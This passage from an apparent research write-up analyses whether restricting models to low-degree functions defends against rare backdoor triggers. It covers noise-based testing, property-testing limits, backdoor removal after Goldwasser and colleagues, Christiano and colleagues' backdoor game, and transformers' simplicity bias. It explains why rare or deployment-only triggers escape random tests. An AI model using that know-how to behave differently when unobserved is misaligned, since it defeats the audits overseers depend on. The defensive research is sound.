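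Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning AC0 under Locally Sampleable Graphical Models*, analyze shallow circuits by expressing dependent inputs as functions of independent random draws. They generate an input by resampling one bit at a time given its neighbors. About log n of the draws are usually enough to determine any one bit's final value. The circuit then becomes a function of independent draws and has a low-degree approximation, which a reverse procedure turns back into a polynomial in the original bits. The method needs weak dependence. In an Ising model where each bit has at most four neighbors and all couplings are equal, the method allows agreement between two neighbors to multiply a string's relative probability by a factor between about 0.88 and 1.14.

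Both of these learning results allow a small average error ε, so the learned function can miss a trigger rarer than ε, as it could with fair bits.

Dependence between inputs also complicates the decomposition. *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (2023) proves that a unique decomposition exists under two conditions that exclude extreme forms of dependence. But pieces for different sets of variables need not be orthogonal, so their weights may not add up to the function's mean square. According to *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2025), the pieces generally have no closed-form expression when inputs are dependent, and computing them is intractable. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) gives an explicit basis for continuous inputs in a bounded box, if their joint density has an upper bound and a positive lower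 bound.

### Natural language

None of these theorems covers natural language. The δ^d lemma gives no useful bound for ordinary text, because δ is zero or extremely small. The first bit of each ASCII byte is always 0, and often only one letter is plausible given the rest of the sentence. The results on graphical models assume weak dependence or a limited number of neighbors, but a name on the first page of a document can determine a word on the last.

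A useful theorem would show that if a low-degree model misbehaves on some plausible prompt, it also misbehaves on a reasonable fraction of ordinary prompts. The deployment bit rules out any such theorem based on degree alone. The theorem would also have to assume something about which clues ordinary text contains, and in what combinations.

A tester can instead change the distribution by adding noise to real prompts. If every bit of a prompt flips independently with probability η, where η is at most 1/2, then each bit of the noisy prompt takes either value with probability at least η, whatever the other bits are. Noisy text is therefore η-unbiased, however strongly the original text constrains its bits. For a model and an intended function of degree at most 3 in the bits, the lemma gives:

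| Chance of flipping each bit | Characters changed (8 bits each) | Smallest possible disagreement | Random tests for 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 6.9 million |
| 5% | 34% | 1 in 8,000 | about 55,000 |
| 10% | 57% | 1 in 1,000 | about 6,900 |
| 50% | 99.6% | 1 in 8 | 52 |

At 1% noise, people can still read most prompts and judge the answers, and the number of tests is manageable. At 10%, the text is mostly unreadable. Noise in tokens requires far more tests, because a random replacement rarely produces the token that matters. If each token has a 10% chance of being replaced with a uniformly random one, the smallest possible disagreement at degree 2 in tokens is about one in 430 billion.

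## Checking that a model is in the class, or replacing it with one that is

The guarantees so far assume that the model has low degree. An auditor who receives a finished model would have to verify this, and neither testing the model nor analyzing its circuit does so reliably. But the auditor can sometimes build a replacement that has low degree by construction, using the suspect model only for hints.

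### What membership tests miss

Property testing is the study of how to check whether a function belongs to a class by evaluating it on a few inputs. The classic example is the linearity test of Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld, which checks whether a ±1-valued function f is a parity. The tester draws two random inputs x and y, multiplies them bit by bit to get a third input xy, and accepts if f(x)f(y) = f(xy). Every parity passes, because (xy)^S = x^S y^S.

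The test often rejects functions that are far from every parity. Substituting the Fourier expansion into E[f(x)f(y)f(xy)] gives Σ f̂(S)³, so the test accepts with probability ½ + ½Σ f̂(S)³. The squared coefficients sum to 1, so the sum of the cubes is at most the largest coefficient. If f disagrees with its nearest parity on a fraction ε of inputs, that coefficient is 1 − 2ε, so the test rejects with probability at least ε.

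A rare trigger makes ε tiny. Suppose f is a parity whose output is flipped on 1 in 1,048,576 inputs. Each of the test's three inputs is uniformly random on its own, so one run includes a trigger input with probability at most 3 in 1,048,576. Ten thousand runs, which evaluate the model 30,000 times, detect the trigger with probability below 3%. Comparing the model with the correct parity on 30,000 random inputs would detect it with about the same probability.

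A similar test for higher degrees draws a random input x and d + 1 random strings r₁, …, r_{d+1}, then evaluates f at the 2^(d+1) inputs that result from multiplying x by any subset of these strings. If f takes values ±1 and has degree at most d, the product of all these outputs is always +1. When bits and outputs are written as 0 and 1, f has integer coefficients and can be reduced modulo 2. Adding f(x + r) to f(x) then cancels the highest-degree terms, so each of the d + 1 strings lowers the degree by at least one and the final sum is 0, which corresponds to a product of +1. Long parities also pass, because they have degree 1 modulo 2. At degree 3 the test uses 16 inputs, so the probability that any of them sets off a trigger of density δ is at most 16δ.

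Choosing the inputs more cleverly does not avoid the problem. Suppose an attacker takes a member of the class and flips its output on a randomly placed set of density δ. Until the tester hits that set, every answer matches the original member's, so the tester's choices cannot depend on where the set is. With q evaluations, the chance of hitting it is at most qδ.

A property tester is guaranteed to reject only functions that are ε-far from the class, meaning functions that differ from every member on at least a fraction ε of inputs. Eric Blais's tester for k-juntas, which are functions that depend on at most k variables, needs on the order of k log k + k/ε evaluations, so setting ε to one in a billion would take billions of evaluations. For real-valued models, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a tester that accepts functions close to a low-degree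 polynomial at every point and rejects those that are ε-far from all such polynomials. A low-degree polynomial with a rare trigger added can fall between these two cases, where the tester has no guarantee.

### Deciding the degree from a circuit

An auditor who can see the model's circuit might hope to calculate its degree. In general this is coNP-hard, which means that it is at least as hard as proving that a logical formula has no satisfying assignment. The reduction is short:

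1. Take any formula φ on n bits, and add d + 1 new bits.
2. Build a circuit that outputs 1 if φ is true and all the new bits are +1, and outputs 0 otherwise.
3. If no assignment satisfies φ, the circuit always outputs 0, so it has degree 0.
4. If some assignment satisfies φ, fix the first n bits to that assignment. What remains is an AND of d + 1 bits, which has degree d + 1. Fixing bits never raises the degree, so the whole circuit has degree at least d + 1.

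The circuit therefore has degree at most d exactly when φ is unsatisfiable, so a general method for checking degree would also decide satisfiability. If φ has just one satisfying assignment, the auditor is effectively searching for a single trigger.

Neural networks can simulate logic gates, so the problem is equally hard for them. This is a worst-case result, so some models may still be easy to check. The easiest are those whose form makes the degree obvious, such as a list of coefficients for terms of at most d bits.

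### Reading out a low-degree model

If something does guarantee that a model has degree at most d, the auditor can recover its whole polynomial from a modest number of evaluations. Choose any reference input a, and evaluate the model at every input within d bit flips of a. For n = 100 and d = 3 this takes

1 + 100 + 4,950 + 161,700 = 166,751

evaluations, one for each possible term.

To see why this is enough, let yᵢ be 1 if bit i differs from the reference and 0 otherwise. The model is then a sum of terms, one for each set S of at most d bits, and each term is a coefficient c_S times the product of the yᵢ for i in S. Flipping exactly the bits in a set T makes every term zero except those with S contained in T. The reference input therefore gives the constant. After we subtract the terms already known, each single flip gives one degree-1 coefficient, each double flip gives one degree-2 coefficient,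 and so on up to degree d.

Unlike random testing, this readout doesn't require the auditor to know the intended function. For a yes/no model of degree 3, the formula has at most 16 Fourier terms and involves at most 12 bits, so the auditor can list every case in a 4,096-row table. For a degree-1 score on 100 bits, 101 evaluations are enough to recover the formula. The largest possible score is the constant term plus the absolute values of the other Fourier coefficients, so the auditor can determine whether any input exceeds the cutoff. For degree 2 or higher, finding the largest score is NP-hard in general, even when the formula is known.

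Real-valued readouts are also sensitive to rounding. To predict a degree-3 score at the input that differs from the reference in all 100 bits, the formula adds and subtracts the measured values with weights whose absolute values total 1,273,999. If each measurement is off by up to one millionth, the prediction could be off by more than 1.

Suppose there is no guarantee that the model has low degree, and it is a degree-3 function with a rare trigger added. If the trigger contains none of the 166,751 inputs that the readout uses, the readout returns the clean polynomial and gives no sign of the trigger. The auditor can still remove the trigger by deploying this polynomial instead of the model.

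If the attacker knew the reference input, they could corrupt the model's answer there. The readout would then return a different polynomial of degree at most 3, which by the 2^−d lemma is wrong on at least an eighth of inputs. With a secret, random reference, each evaluation is at a uniformly random input. If the model is wrong on one input in a billion, all 166,751 answers are right with probability at least 99.98%. If it is wrong on one input in 10,000, about 17 answers will be wrong on average, and the auditor needs a method that averages over errors.

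### Relearning from clean examples

The low-degree algorithm, which Linial, Mansour and Nisan introduced for learning shallow circuits, uses correctly labeled random examples and ignores the suspect model:

1. Collect m random inputs x with their correct outputs y.
2. For every set S of at most d bits, estimate its Fourier coefficient as the average of y·x^S over the examples.
3. Add up the terms with these estimated coefficients. For a yes/no answer, take the sign of the sum.

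If the outputs are ±1, each estimate has variance at most 1/m. With N possible terms, the expected mean squared error is therefore at most N/m plus the Fourier weight above degree d. The fraction of wrong signs is at most the mean squared error. For degree 3 on 100 bits, about 16.7 million examples bring N/m down to 1%.

If the correct function is exactly a yes/no function of degree 3, the learner can recover it without error. Its coefficients are multiples of 1/4, so rounding each estimate to the nearest multiple gives the true coefficient as long as the estimate is off by less than 1/8. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value, about 2,500 examples are enough to get every estimate that close with 99.9% confidence. The recovered function is then correct on every input, including any that trigger the suspect model.

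For small problems, then, clean data makes the suspect model unnecessary. Larger problems can have too many terms to estimate one by one: with 1,000 bits and degree 10, there are about 2.7 × 10^23. But a yes/no function of degree 10 has at most 262,144 nonzero coefficients, so a learner who knew which terms to look at could ignore the rest.

### Searching for the large coefficients

The Goldreich–Levin algorithm finds every coefficient of at least τ in absolute value without checking each term. It needs to evaluate the function on inputs of its own choosing:

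1. Put all 2^n terms in one group.
2. Take the bits in order. For each bit, split every group into the terms that contain it and the terms that don't.
3. Estimate the Fourier weight of each group to within τ²/4, and discard any group whose estimate is below τ²/2.
4. After the last bit, each surviving group contains a single term.

A group containing a coefficient of at least τ has a weight of at least τ², so the search always keeps it. The search keeps only groups with a weight of at least τ²/4, and the weights of a ±1-valued function total 1, so it keeps at most 4/τ² groups each round. For degree 10, τ is 1/512, so a search over 1,000 bits examines about two billion groups instead of 2.7 × 10^23 terms.

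Estimating a group's weight takes pairs of related inputs. After k bits, a group consists of all terms whose overlap with those k bits is a particular set U. Draw two random settings y and y′ of the first k bits and one random setting z of the rest. Then

weight of the group = E[f(y, z) · f(y′, z) · y^U · y′^U]

For fixed z, averaging f(y, z)·y^U over y keeps only the terms in the group and leaves a function of z. Since y and y′ are independent, averaging the product f(y, z)·y^U·f(y′, z)·y′^U over both gives the square of this function. By Parseval's identity, the mean of that square over z is the group's weight.

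Both inputs in a pair have the same z. Random examples of 1,000-bit inputs almost never share a z, so the algorithm has to query the function, which is possible with a suspect model.

The method is efficient in the technical sense that the computation it needs is polynomial in n and 1/τ, but that can still be a lot of computation. An accuracy of τ²/4 takes roughly 16/τ⁴ pairs per round, not counting a logarithmic factor, which is about a million pairs at degree 5 and a trillion at degree 10.

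### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir showed in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient defender can detect. Goldwasser and colleagues get around this by removing backdoors without detecting them, and they compare this to washing one's hands without being able to see germs. Their method for whole models combines the two algorithms above:

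1. Run the Goldreich–Levin search on the suspect model to get a list of terms with large coefficients.
2. Discard the suspect model's coefficients, and estimate each listed term's coefficient again from clean labeled examples.
3. Deploy the polynomial with the new coefficients, or its sign if the output should be yes or no.

The attacker can influence the result only through the list, so the proof shows that the list is the same whatever the attacker did. The method assumes that inputs are uniformly random and that the correct outputs y are close to a Fourier-heavy function h, whose nonzero coefficients are all at least τ in absolute value. Suppose the suspect model f and h each differ from y by at most τ/6 in root mean square. Then f and h differ from each other by at most τ/3, and so do their coefficients on any given term. In absolute value, the coefficient in f is therefore at least 2τ/3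 for every term in h and at most τ/3 for every other term. The search keeps everything above 2τ/3 and nothing below τ/2, so with high probability it returns exactly the terms of h.

If two yes/no functions disagree on a fraction α of inputs, their mean squared difference is 4α. The suspect model can therefore be wrong on at most a fraction (τ/12)² of inputs. The coefficients of a yes/no function of degree d are multiples of 2^(1−d), so we can take τ = 2^(1−d). The allowed error is then about 2.7 × 10^−5 for degree 5 and 2.6 × 10^−8 for degree 10.

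| Degree of the correct function | τ | Error the method allows | Clean tests without an error, for 99.9% confidence | Half the smallest disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/4 | 1 in 2,304 | about 16,000 | 1 in 16 |
| 5 | 1/16 | 1 in 36,864 | about 255,000 | 1 in 64 |
| 10 | 1/512 | 1 in 37.7 million | about 261 million | 1 in 2,048 |

The last column is the limit for any method that must identify the correct function from the suspect model alone, since a model halfway between two low-degree functions could be a corrupted version of either. The global method has a much stricter limit, and Goldwasser and colleagues explain why the error must stay below about τ². If the correct function has two coefficients of size τ, an attacker can choose one to remove and supply a model with a mean squared error of just τ². The search then misses that term.

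An auditor can check the suspect model's error rate with ordinary random tests, without trusting the supplier. The assumption about the correct outputs is harder to defend, because the clean labels must agree with a Fourier-heavy function to within (τ/12)². At degree 5, this allows fewer than three labeling mistakes in 100,000, and human labels are rarely that accurate.

The method can also remove rare behavior that people want. In the earlier example of an alarm that should go off only when 20 particular bits are all +1, the correct function is almost a constant, which is as Fourier-heavy as a function can be. The method therefore returns the constant, and the alarm never goes off. Goldwasser and colleagues guarantee that the replacement is accurate on average and that the attacker has almost no influence over it, but they don't guarantee that it is correct on every input.

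That stronger result does follow if the labels come exactly from a yes/no function of degree d, because the auditor can then round the new coefficients, as in the low-degree algorithm. At degree 5, the auditor has at most 256 terms to estimate, and about 27,000 clean examples are enough to recover the function exactly with 99.9% confidence. Without rounding, small errors in the coefficients could add up on a few inputs and flip the sign there.

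The suspect model helps most when the degree is around log₂ n, because relearning with the low-degree algorithm then takes about n^(log n) steps, while the replacement method takes polynomial time. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn even juntas of log₂ n bits from random examples alone.

### Correcting one answer at a time

A user who needs the answer at only one input, x*, doesn't have to rebuild the model and can instead use the product from the low-degree test. For a yes/no function h of degree at most 3, the outputs at the test's 16 inputs multiply to +1, so if x* is one of those inputs, the output there equals the product of the other 15. Each of the other inputs is uniformly random, even if an attacker chose x*.

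If the suspect model agrees with h on all but one input in 1,000, one round of 15 queries gives h(x*) with probability at least 98.5%, and a majority vote over five rounds, or 75 queries, is wrong with probability below 0.004%. This holds for every x*, including the trigger. In general, a round takes 2^(d+1) − 1 queries, so majority voting works if the model's error rate is below about 1 in 2^(d+2). At degree 10 that limit is about 1 in 4,100, a much higher error rate than the global method allows.

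Amireddy and colleagues prove that local correction is possible almost up to the theoretical limit of 2^−(d+1), even for real-valued outputs. Their method needs about (log n)^d queries, ignoring smaller factors, while the number for yes/no outputs doesn't depend on n. For real outputs, the number of queries must grow with n even at degree 1. The difficulty is finding inputs that look random but whose values still determine the value at x*. The subset products above work modulo 2, but ordinary addition and subtraction require a more elaborate set of inputs.

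Larger number systems allow a simpler method, which Alam and Saalmann (2026), in *Backdoors in ML*, notes from an MIT course, describe for inputs from a finite field:

1. Draw a random direction b and consider the line x* + tb.
2. Query the model at t = 1, 2, …, d + 1. Each of these points is uniformly random on its own.
3. Along the line, the correct function is a polynomial in the single variable t with degree at most d, so d + 1 values determine it. Fit it and read off its value at t = 0, which is the answer at x*.

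If the model is wrong on at most 1/(3(d + 1)) of inputs, all d + 1 answers are right with probability at least 2/3, and repeating the procedure makes the result reliable. At degree 3, this allows errors on up to one input in 12. The field needs at least d + 2 elements, which rules out bits, because a line in arithmetic modulo 2 contains only two points.

Randomized smoothing, a common defense against adversarial inputs, looks similar, but it queries the model at points close to x* and takes a vote. An attacker can make the vote wrong by corrupting the model throughout the neighborhood of x*, which may contain a negligible fraction of all inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this by making each query uniformly random over all inputs.

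For real-valued inputs, points spread evenly along a line through the center of a ball would be far from uniform over the ball, because in 100 dimensions, for example, half the volume lies beyond 99.3% of the radius. Goldwasser and colleagues instead choose the distance r from x* with probability density proportional to r^(n−1), where n is the dimension. This makes each point uniform over the ball (or over any bounded convex set), but the points then tend to be close to one another and far from x*. If a linear function is measured at distances 0.98 and 0.99, its value at x* is 99 times the first measurement minus 98 times the second, so small errors could grow by a factor of 197.

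For linear functions in n dimensions, their basic method turns errors of up to δ/(20n) into errors of up to δ, and the attacker can control where in that range the answer falls. If the labels have only benign noise, a refined version removes systematic bias and lets errors grow more slowly. At degree d, an error of δ in the corrected answer requires the suspect model to be accurate to within

δ / (4(80nd²)^d)

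on most inputs. For n = 100 and d = 3, the denominator is about 1.5 × 10^15. Getting an answer right to within 0.01 would take a model accurate to about 7 × 10^−18, which is finer than standard 64-bit arithmetic can represent for numbers near 1.

Better algorithms cannot entirely avoid this kind of growth. For even d, the polynomial (1 − |x|²)^(d/2), where |x| is the distance from the center of the n-dimensional unit ball, equals 1 at the center but is less than n^(−d/4) on all but a fraction e^(−√n/2) of the ball. With n = 10,000 and d = 4, it is below 0.0001 almost everywhere. If errors of that size are allowed, a defender who sees only a model that outputs zero cannot tell whether the correct value at the center is 0 or 1.

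### Why real prompts break the method

All these corrections rely on the suspect model's answers to random inputs. No black-box method of this kind can work for every input distribution and still be substantially more efficient than relearning from scratch. Goldwasser and colleagues derive this from a 2009 theorem by Vitaly Feldman. Suppose a method worked for every distribution. A learner could collect a large enough set of clean examples, treat it as the entire input distribution, and run the method on it. If the method queried an input in the set, the learner would look up the answer. The learner could make up answers for all other inputs, because they have probability zero under this distribution. The learner would then have an accurate model without needing a suspect model.

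The made-up answers illustrate a real problem. A chatbot may answer ordinary prompts accurately but output anything in response to random bits. A correction that queries it on random bits would then combine meaningless answers.

Alam and Saalmann list as an open question, as of April 2026, whether natural language is "randomly self-reducible in any meaningful way". This would require a way to turn any prompt into several others that each look typical on their own, and then to calculate the answer to the original from the answers to the others. Addition allows this, because we can find x + y by adding a random number to x, subtracting it from y, and adding the results. Paraphrasing a prompt doesn't obviously work, because an attacker could make the model misbehave whenever a prompt has a certain meaning, however the user phrases it.

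A model's answers can be corrected on a small scale using prompt templates with switches that choose between passages. Suppose the correct answer is a yes/no function of degree at most 3 in the switches, and the model is right on 99.9% of the template's prompts. The 15-query method can then correct the model's answer to any prompt in the template by querying the model on 15 other settings of the switches, all of which give readable prompts. A model that misbehaves whenever a deployment marker is present would fail the accuracy condition, but ordinary tests with random settings would expose it.

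### Flagging a trigger at run time

In the backdoor game of Christiano and colleagues, the attacker can choose any input distribution, but the trigger is chosen at random. Goldwasser and colleagues instead assume that the attacker cannot control the distribution but can target any input. The defender's resources also differ. In the game, the defender can inspect the model's code but has no correctly labeled examples.

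It matters that the attacker chooses the original function f before seeing the trigger x*. If the attacker saw x* first, the defender could fail even on a class with a VC dimension of only 1, such as the functions that equal 1 at a single input and 0 elsewhere. The attacker could let f equal 1 only at x*, and let f* equal 1 only at some other random input. Whether given f or f*, the defender would receive a function that equals 1 at one random input, along with an unrelated input to judge, so no defender could beat a coin flip.

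With the rules as they stand, Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing time can win with probability at least 1 − 15Vε, where V is the VC dimension and ε is the largest fraction of inputs on which the attacker may change the output. The defender does this by relearning the function several times, from about 1/(5ε) examples each time, and taking a vote. They also prove that an attacker can limit any defender's probability of winning to at most 1 − ½(V − 1)ε or ½, whichever is higher.

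For degree-d threshold functions, V is the number of possible terms in the score, which is 166,751 for degree 3 on 100 bits. The defender can therefore win 99% of the time if ε is at most about one in 250 million, and no defender can if ε is above about one in 8.3 million. A tester who can recognize wrong outputs would find any trigger denser than one in 250 million with 99.9% confidence by running about 1.7 billion random tests. Together the two methods cover every density if the trigger is random. For a fixed degree, the defender doesn't need unlimited time, because fitting a threshold function to examples is a linear programming problem, but the guarantee then requires somewhat rarer triggers.

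The depth check for decision trees on uniformly random bits takes no longer than running the model once. Suppose trees have at most 1,000 leaves, the attacker may change fewer than one output in 10 billion, and the defender wants to win 99% of the time. The rule is to flag any input that reaches a leaf at depth 17 or more, where depth counts the distinct bits read on the way. It works for the following reasons:

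1. A random input reaches a given leaf at depth 17 with probability 2^−17, or about 0.0008%. With at most 1,000 leaves, fewer than 1% of random inputs get that deep, so false alarms are rare.
2. The trigger is also a random input, so in the original tree it reaches a leaf at depth 16 or less with probability above 99%.
3. The two trees disagree on every input that reaches the same pair of leaves as the trigger. If the leaves have depths a and b, this is at least a fraction 2^−(a+b) of all inputs.
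4. That fraction must be below one in 10 billion, so a + b is at least 34. With a at most 16, the trigger's leaf in the modified tree has depth at least 18, and the rule flags it.

The rule effectively cuts the tree off at depth 16 and gives no answer for inputs that would go deeper. A tree of depth 16 has degree at most 16, so the defender has capped the degree while losing answers on fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs.

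This does not generalize to flagging any input that causes unusual activity inside a model. Christiano and colleagues report a counterexample found by Thomas Read. It modifies the formula "xₙ and xₙ₋₁" so that it is also true when the first n − 1 bits are all true, which changes the output on only one input. Written plainly, the modified formula contains a long AND that is almost never true, so a defender could detect the trigger. But the same formula can be nested so that every gate receives every combination of input values on at least an eighth of random inputs. A defender would then have to rewrite the formula before looking for unusual activity.

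In general circuits, cryptography can hide a backdoor so well that no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction, which relies on program obfuscation. But they think it could plausibly produce models that are hard to understand in a looser sense. Unlike the defender in the game, a developer worried about deceptive alignment also has a record of the whole training process, including the data.

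## Whether training or spectral penalties keep networks low-degree

Experiments show that ordinary training favors simple functions, although it does not limit a network's degree. If this preference were strong enough, it might keep trained networks close to the low-degree class without an explicit restriction. However, a rare trigger is extremely simple by the usual measures, and language models learn triggers from a few hundred examples. A penalty on a network's Fourier coefficients can be more effective, but only if the developer can compute the penalty exactly.

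### Early evidence of a simplicity bias

*Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* (2022) proposed that gradient descent favors low-degree solutions. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) tested this hypothesis by leaving certain inputs out of the training data. Many functions fit the remaining data perfectly, so a network's outputs on the missing inputs show which one it learned.

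In one experiment, the inputs had 15 bits, the target function was x₁x₂, and the training data never had x₁ and x₂ both equal to −1. A transformer learned a function very close to x₁ + x₂ − 1, which matches x₁x₂ on all the training inputs but has degree 1 instead of 2. On the missing inputs it equals −3, while the correct answer is +1. The transformer also came close to the lowest-degree solution for two other target functions, averaged over 10 runs each. Abbe and colleagues proved that some simpler models, including certain linear networks, have the same bias toward low-degree solutions. Ordinary multilayer networks showed a weaker bias.

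Other researchers measured sensitivity instead of degree. The sensitivity of a yes/no function at an input is the number of bits in that input that change the output when flipped one at a time. The average sensitivity over all inputs equals the function's total influence.

*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads its input one symbol at a time. Transformers had lower average sensitivity than LSTMs, both with random weights and after training on 1,000 random 40-bit strings with random labels, in 100 runs on each of 20 datasets. Transformers also learned the parity of 4 bits out of 40 from 30,000 examples, even when 5–20% of the labels were wrong, while LSTMs memorized the examples and did no better than chance on new ones. However, LSTMs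 easily learned the parity of all 40 bits, which transformers struggled to learn.

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explained the difficulty with parity. For long inputs, they proved that tiny random changes to the weights of a transformer with ±1 outputs must change those outputs by a mean square of at least about

(average sensitivity) / (number of input bits)

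minus a term that shrinks as the network gets wider. For full parity the fraction is 1, so a transformer that computes it stops working after almost any small change to its weights, and training is unlikely to find such a fragile solution. In experiments on inputs of 4 to 30 bits, fragility grew with length for parity but hardly at all for majority vote or for copying the first bit.

For natural language, the evidence is less clear. Bhattamishra and colleagues did not find that transformers reached lower sensitivity than LSTMs on two sets of movie reviews. Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, did find lower sensitivity on language and image tasks, but they measured it by adding a little noise to the network's internal representation of one token or image patch. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the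 learning dynamics of transformers*, found that transformers trained on text first learn interactions between a few tokens, then continue to learn interactions among more tokens after progress on the simpler ones levels off. Learning low-degree terms first therefore does not limit the degree a network eventually reaches.

*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) traces the preference largely to the network's activation function, the nonlinear function that each neuron applies to its input.

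### A clue that never varies in training

The experiments of Abbe and colleagues are relevant to the earlier example of a bit b that is +1 in deployment and −1 in every test. If b is also −1 throughout training, a model that ignores b and one that switches behavior when b changes fit the data equally well. Ignoring b usually gives a lower degree, so a network strongly biased toward low-degree functions should ignore it.

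Abbe and colleagues tested this case directly, with a 16-bit input and a correct answer equal to the product of two bits, one of which stayed at +1 during training. Transformers in which every position can read every other learned to ignore the frozen bit. Most language models use causal attention, which lets each position read only earlier ones. With causal attention and no explicit information about position, the network depended heavily on the frozen bit in two of the eight arrangements tested. In the worse one it learned, on average over 10 runs,

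0.45x₂ + 0.55x₁x₂

where x₁ was the frozen bit. This equals x₂ throughout training, but when x₁ becomes −1 it changes to −0.10x₂, which has the opposite sign. When the network also received position information, the largest coefficient on the unwanted product was 0.17, and the sign of the output no longer changed.

This is modest evidence against one route to a rare trigger, where a network happens to attach a new behavior to a clue that never varied in training. The inputs were very short, and the clue was a single bit. The preference also applies only among functions that fit the training data, so it offers no protection if the data rewards the triggered behavior.

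### Why a trigger looks simple on average

The 20-bit AND has an average sensitivity of about 0.00004. By this measure, it is far simpler than a function that copies one bit.

| Function | Average sensitivity | Worst-case sensitivity | Degree | Rarer answer occurs on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND of 20 bits | 0.00004 | 20 | 20 | 1 input in 1,048,576 |
| First bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 in 2 |
| Majority of 21 bits | 3.7 | 11 | 21 | 1 in 2 |
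| Parity of 20 bits | 20 | 20 | 20 | 1 in 2 |

A bias toward low average sensitivity therefore does not work against rare triggers. For the 20-bit AND in a 1,000-bit prompt, the fraction in Hahn and Rofin's bound is about 4×10^−8, so their theorem gives no reason to expect the AND to be fragile or hard to learn.

Sampling makes the problem worse. For inputs longer than 10 bits, Bhattamishra and colleagues estimated a network's sensitivity from 10,000 random strings. The 20-bit AND is sensitive only on the trigger and its 20 neighbors, which are 21 of the 1,048,576 settings of those bits. A sample of 10,000 strings would contain none of them about 82% of the time, giving an estimated sensitivity of exactly zero.

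Some networks even favor rare behavior before training begins. Mingard and Skalse (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, studied a single artificial neuron with random weights and a cutoff of zero. They proved that, on n-bit inputs written as 0s and 1s, the number of inputs on which it outputs 1 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2^n − 1. With 20 bits, it has about a one-in-a-million chance of outputting 1 on exactly one input. For a function chosen by flipping a coin for every input, the chance is less than one in 10^300,000. Adding layers strengthens the bias toward nearly constant functions, which include some functions with rare triggers.

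### What the 2026 theorems and measurements exclude

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, look at sensitivity input by input. In their main theorem, a transformer with random weights almost surely has at least

N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5)

inputs where no single flip changes the output, once the input length N is large enough. Here D is the network's width and L its number of layers. The theorem excludes any function with too few such inputs. Copying the first bit is one of these functions, because flipping that bit always changes the output. The 20-bit AND passes easily, since no single flip matters on 99.998% of its inputs. The theorem thus excludes one of the simplest functions there is while allowing the trigger.

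A second theorem in the same paper does rule out triggers, along with almost everything else. Transformers usually include a small positive constant that prevents division by zero when they rescale their internal values. If this constant and the range of the weights stay fixed as the input length N grows, the effect of any one input bit on the output shrinks in proportion to 1/N. For long enough inputs, the network therefore cannot compute any non-constant yes/no function with a fixed margin between its yes and no scores. But transformers reliably learned to copy the first bit at the lengths Kövér and colleagues tested, so the theorem gives no practical protection against triggers at those lengths.

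Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, estimated how much weight pretrained language models have at high degree. They added noise to all 256 tokens of an input and measured how closely the outputs with and without noise matched. If noise barely changes the output, little of the weight can be at high degree. Their bounds on the weight at degree 15 or more are 0.0005 for GPT-2 and 0.02 for RoBERTa, which they label as percentages. Even 0.02% would allow a trigger that flips a yes/no output on one input in 20,000. Their calculation also assumes that inputs are normally distributed, which real text is not.

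### Worst-case sensitivity and Huang's theorem

A limit on worst-case sensitivity would exclude rare triggers. Suppose flipping one bit never changes a function's output at more than s of the n positions. Let T be the set of inputs on which it gives its rarer answer. Each input in T has at most s neighbors outside T, so it has at least n − s neighbors inside. A nonempty set in which every input has at least m neighbors inside the set must contain at least 2^m inputs, by induction on m:

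1. For m = 0, the set contains at least one input.
2. For m ≥ 1, pick two neighboring inputs in the set and split the set by the bit on which they differ. Neither half is empty.
3. Each input has at most one neighbor in the other half, so it keeps at least m − 1 neighbors in its own. By the induction assumption, each half contains at least 2^(m−1) inputs, which gives 2^m in total.

The set T therefore contains at least 2^(n−s) inputs, a fraction of at least 2^−s. If a model and its intended function both have worst-case sensitivity at most s, each input has at most 2s positions where a flip can change whether they agree. By the same argument, they either agree everywhere or disagree on at least a fraction 4^−s of inputs.

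Huang's theorem connects this measure to degree. As Vasudeva and colleagues state it, the degree of a yes/no function is at most the square of its worst-case sensitivity. Hao Huang's proof in 2019 settled a question that had been open for about three decades, and it is short:

1. Take a function of degree d and one of its terms with d bits. Fixing all the other bits leaves that term's coefficient unchanged, so what remains is a function g of d bits that has a nonzero correlation with their parity.
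2. Since the correlation is not zero, g either agrees with parity on more than half of its inputs or disagrees with it on more than half. Call that majority A.
3. Flipping a bit always changes the parity. If two neighbors are both in A, g must therefore give different answers on them.
4. Huang proved that any set containing more than half of all d-bit strings includes a string with at least √d neighbors in the set. At that string, at least √d flips change g, so the original function has worst-case sensitivity at least √d.

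Craig Gotsman and Nathan Linial had worked out the first three steps in 1992. For the last step, Huang wrote the neighbor relation as a matrix and gave some entries minus signs, so that the square of the matrix is d times the identity. Half of its eigenvalues are then √d. If fewer than half of the rows and the matching columns are deleted, the largest eigenvalue of the remaining matrix is still at least √d. It cannot exceed the largest number of nonzero entries in a row, which is the largest number of neighbors.

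If two different functions have sensitivity s = 3, Huang's theorem limits their degree to 9, so they disagree on at least one input in 512. The direct argument gives one in 64. But neither result helps with a trained network unless we can show that s is small. This requires checking the network's most sensitive input, and for a rare trigger, random sampling misses the sensitive inputs.

### Language models learn triggers from a few hundred documents

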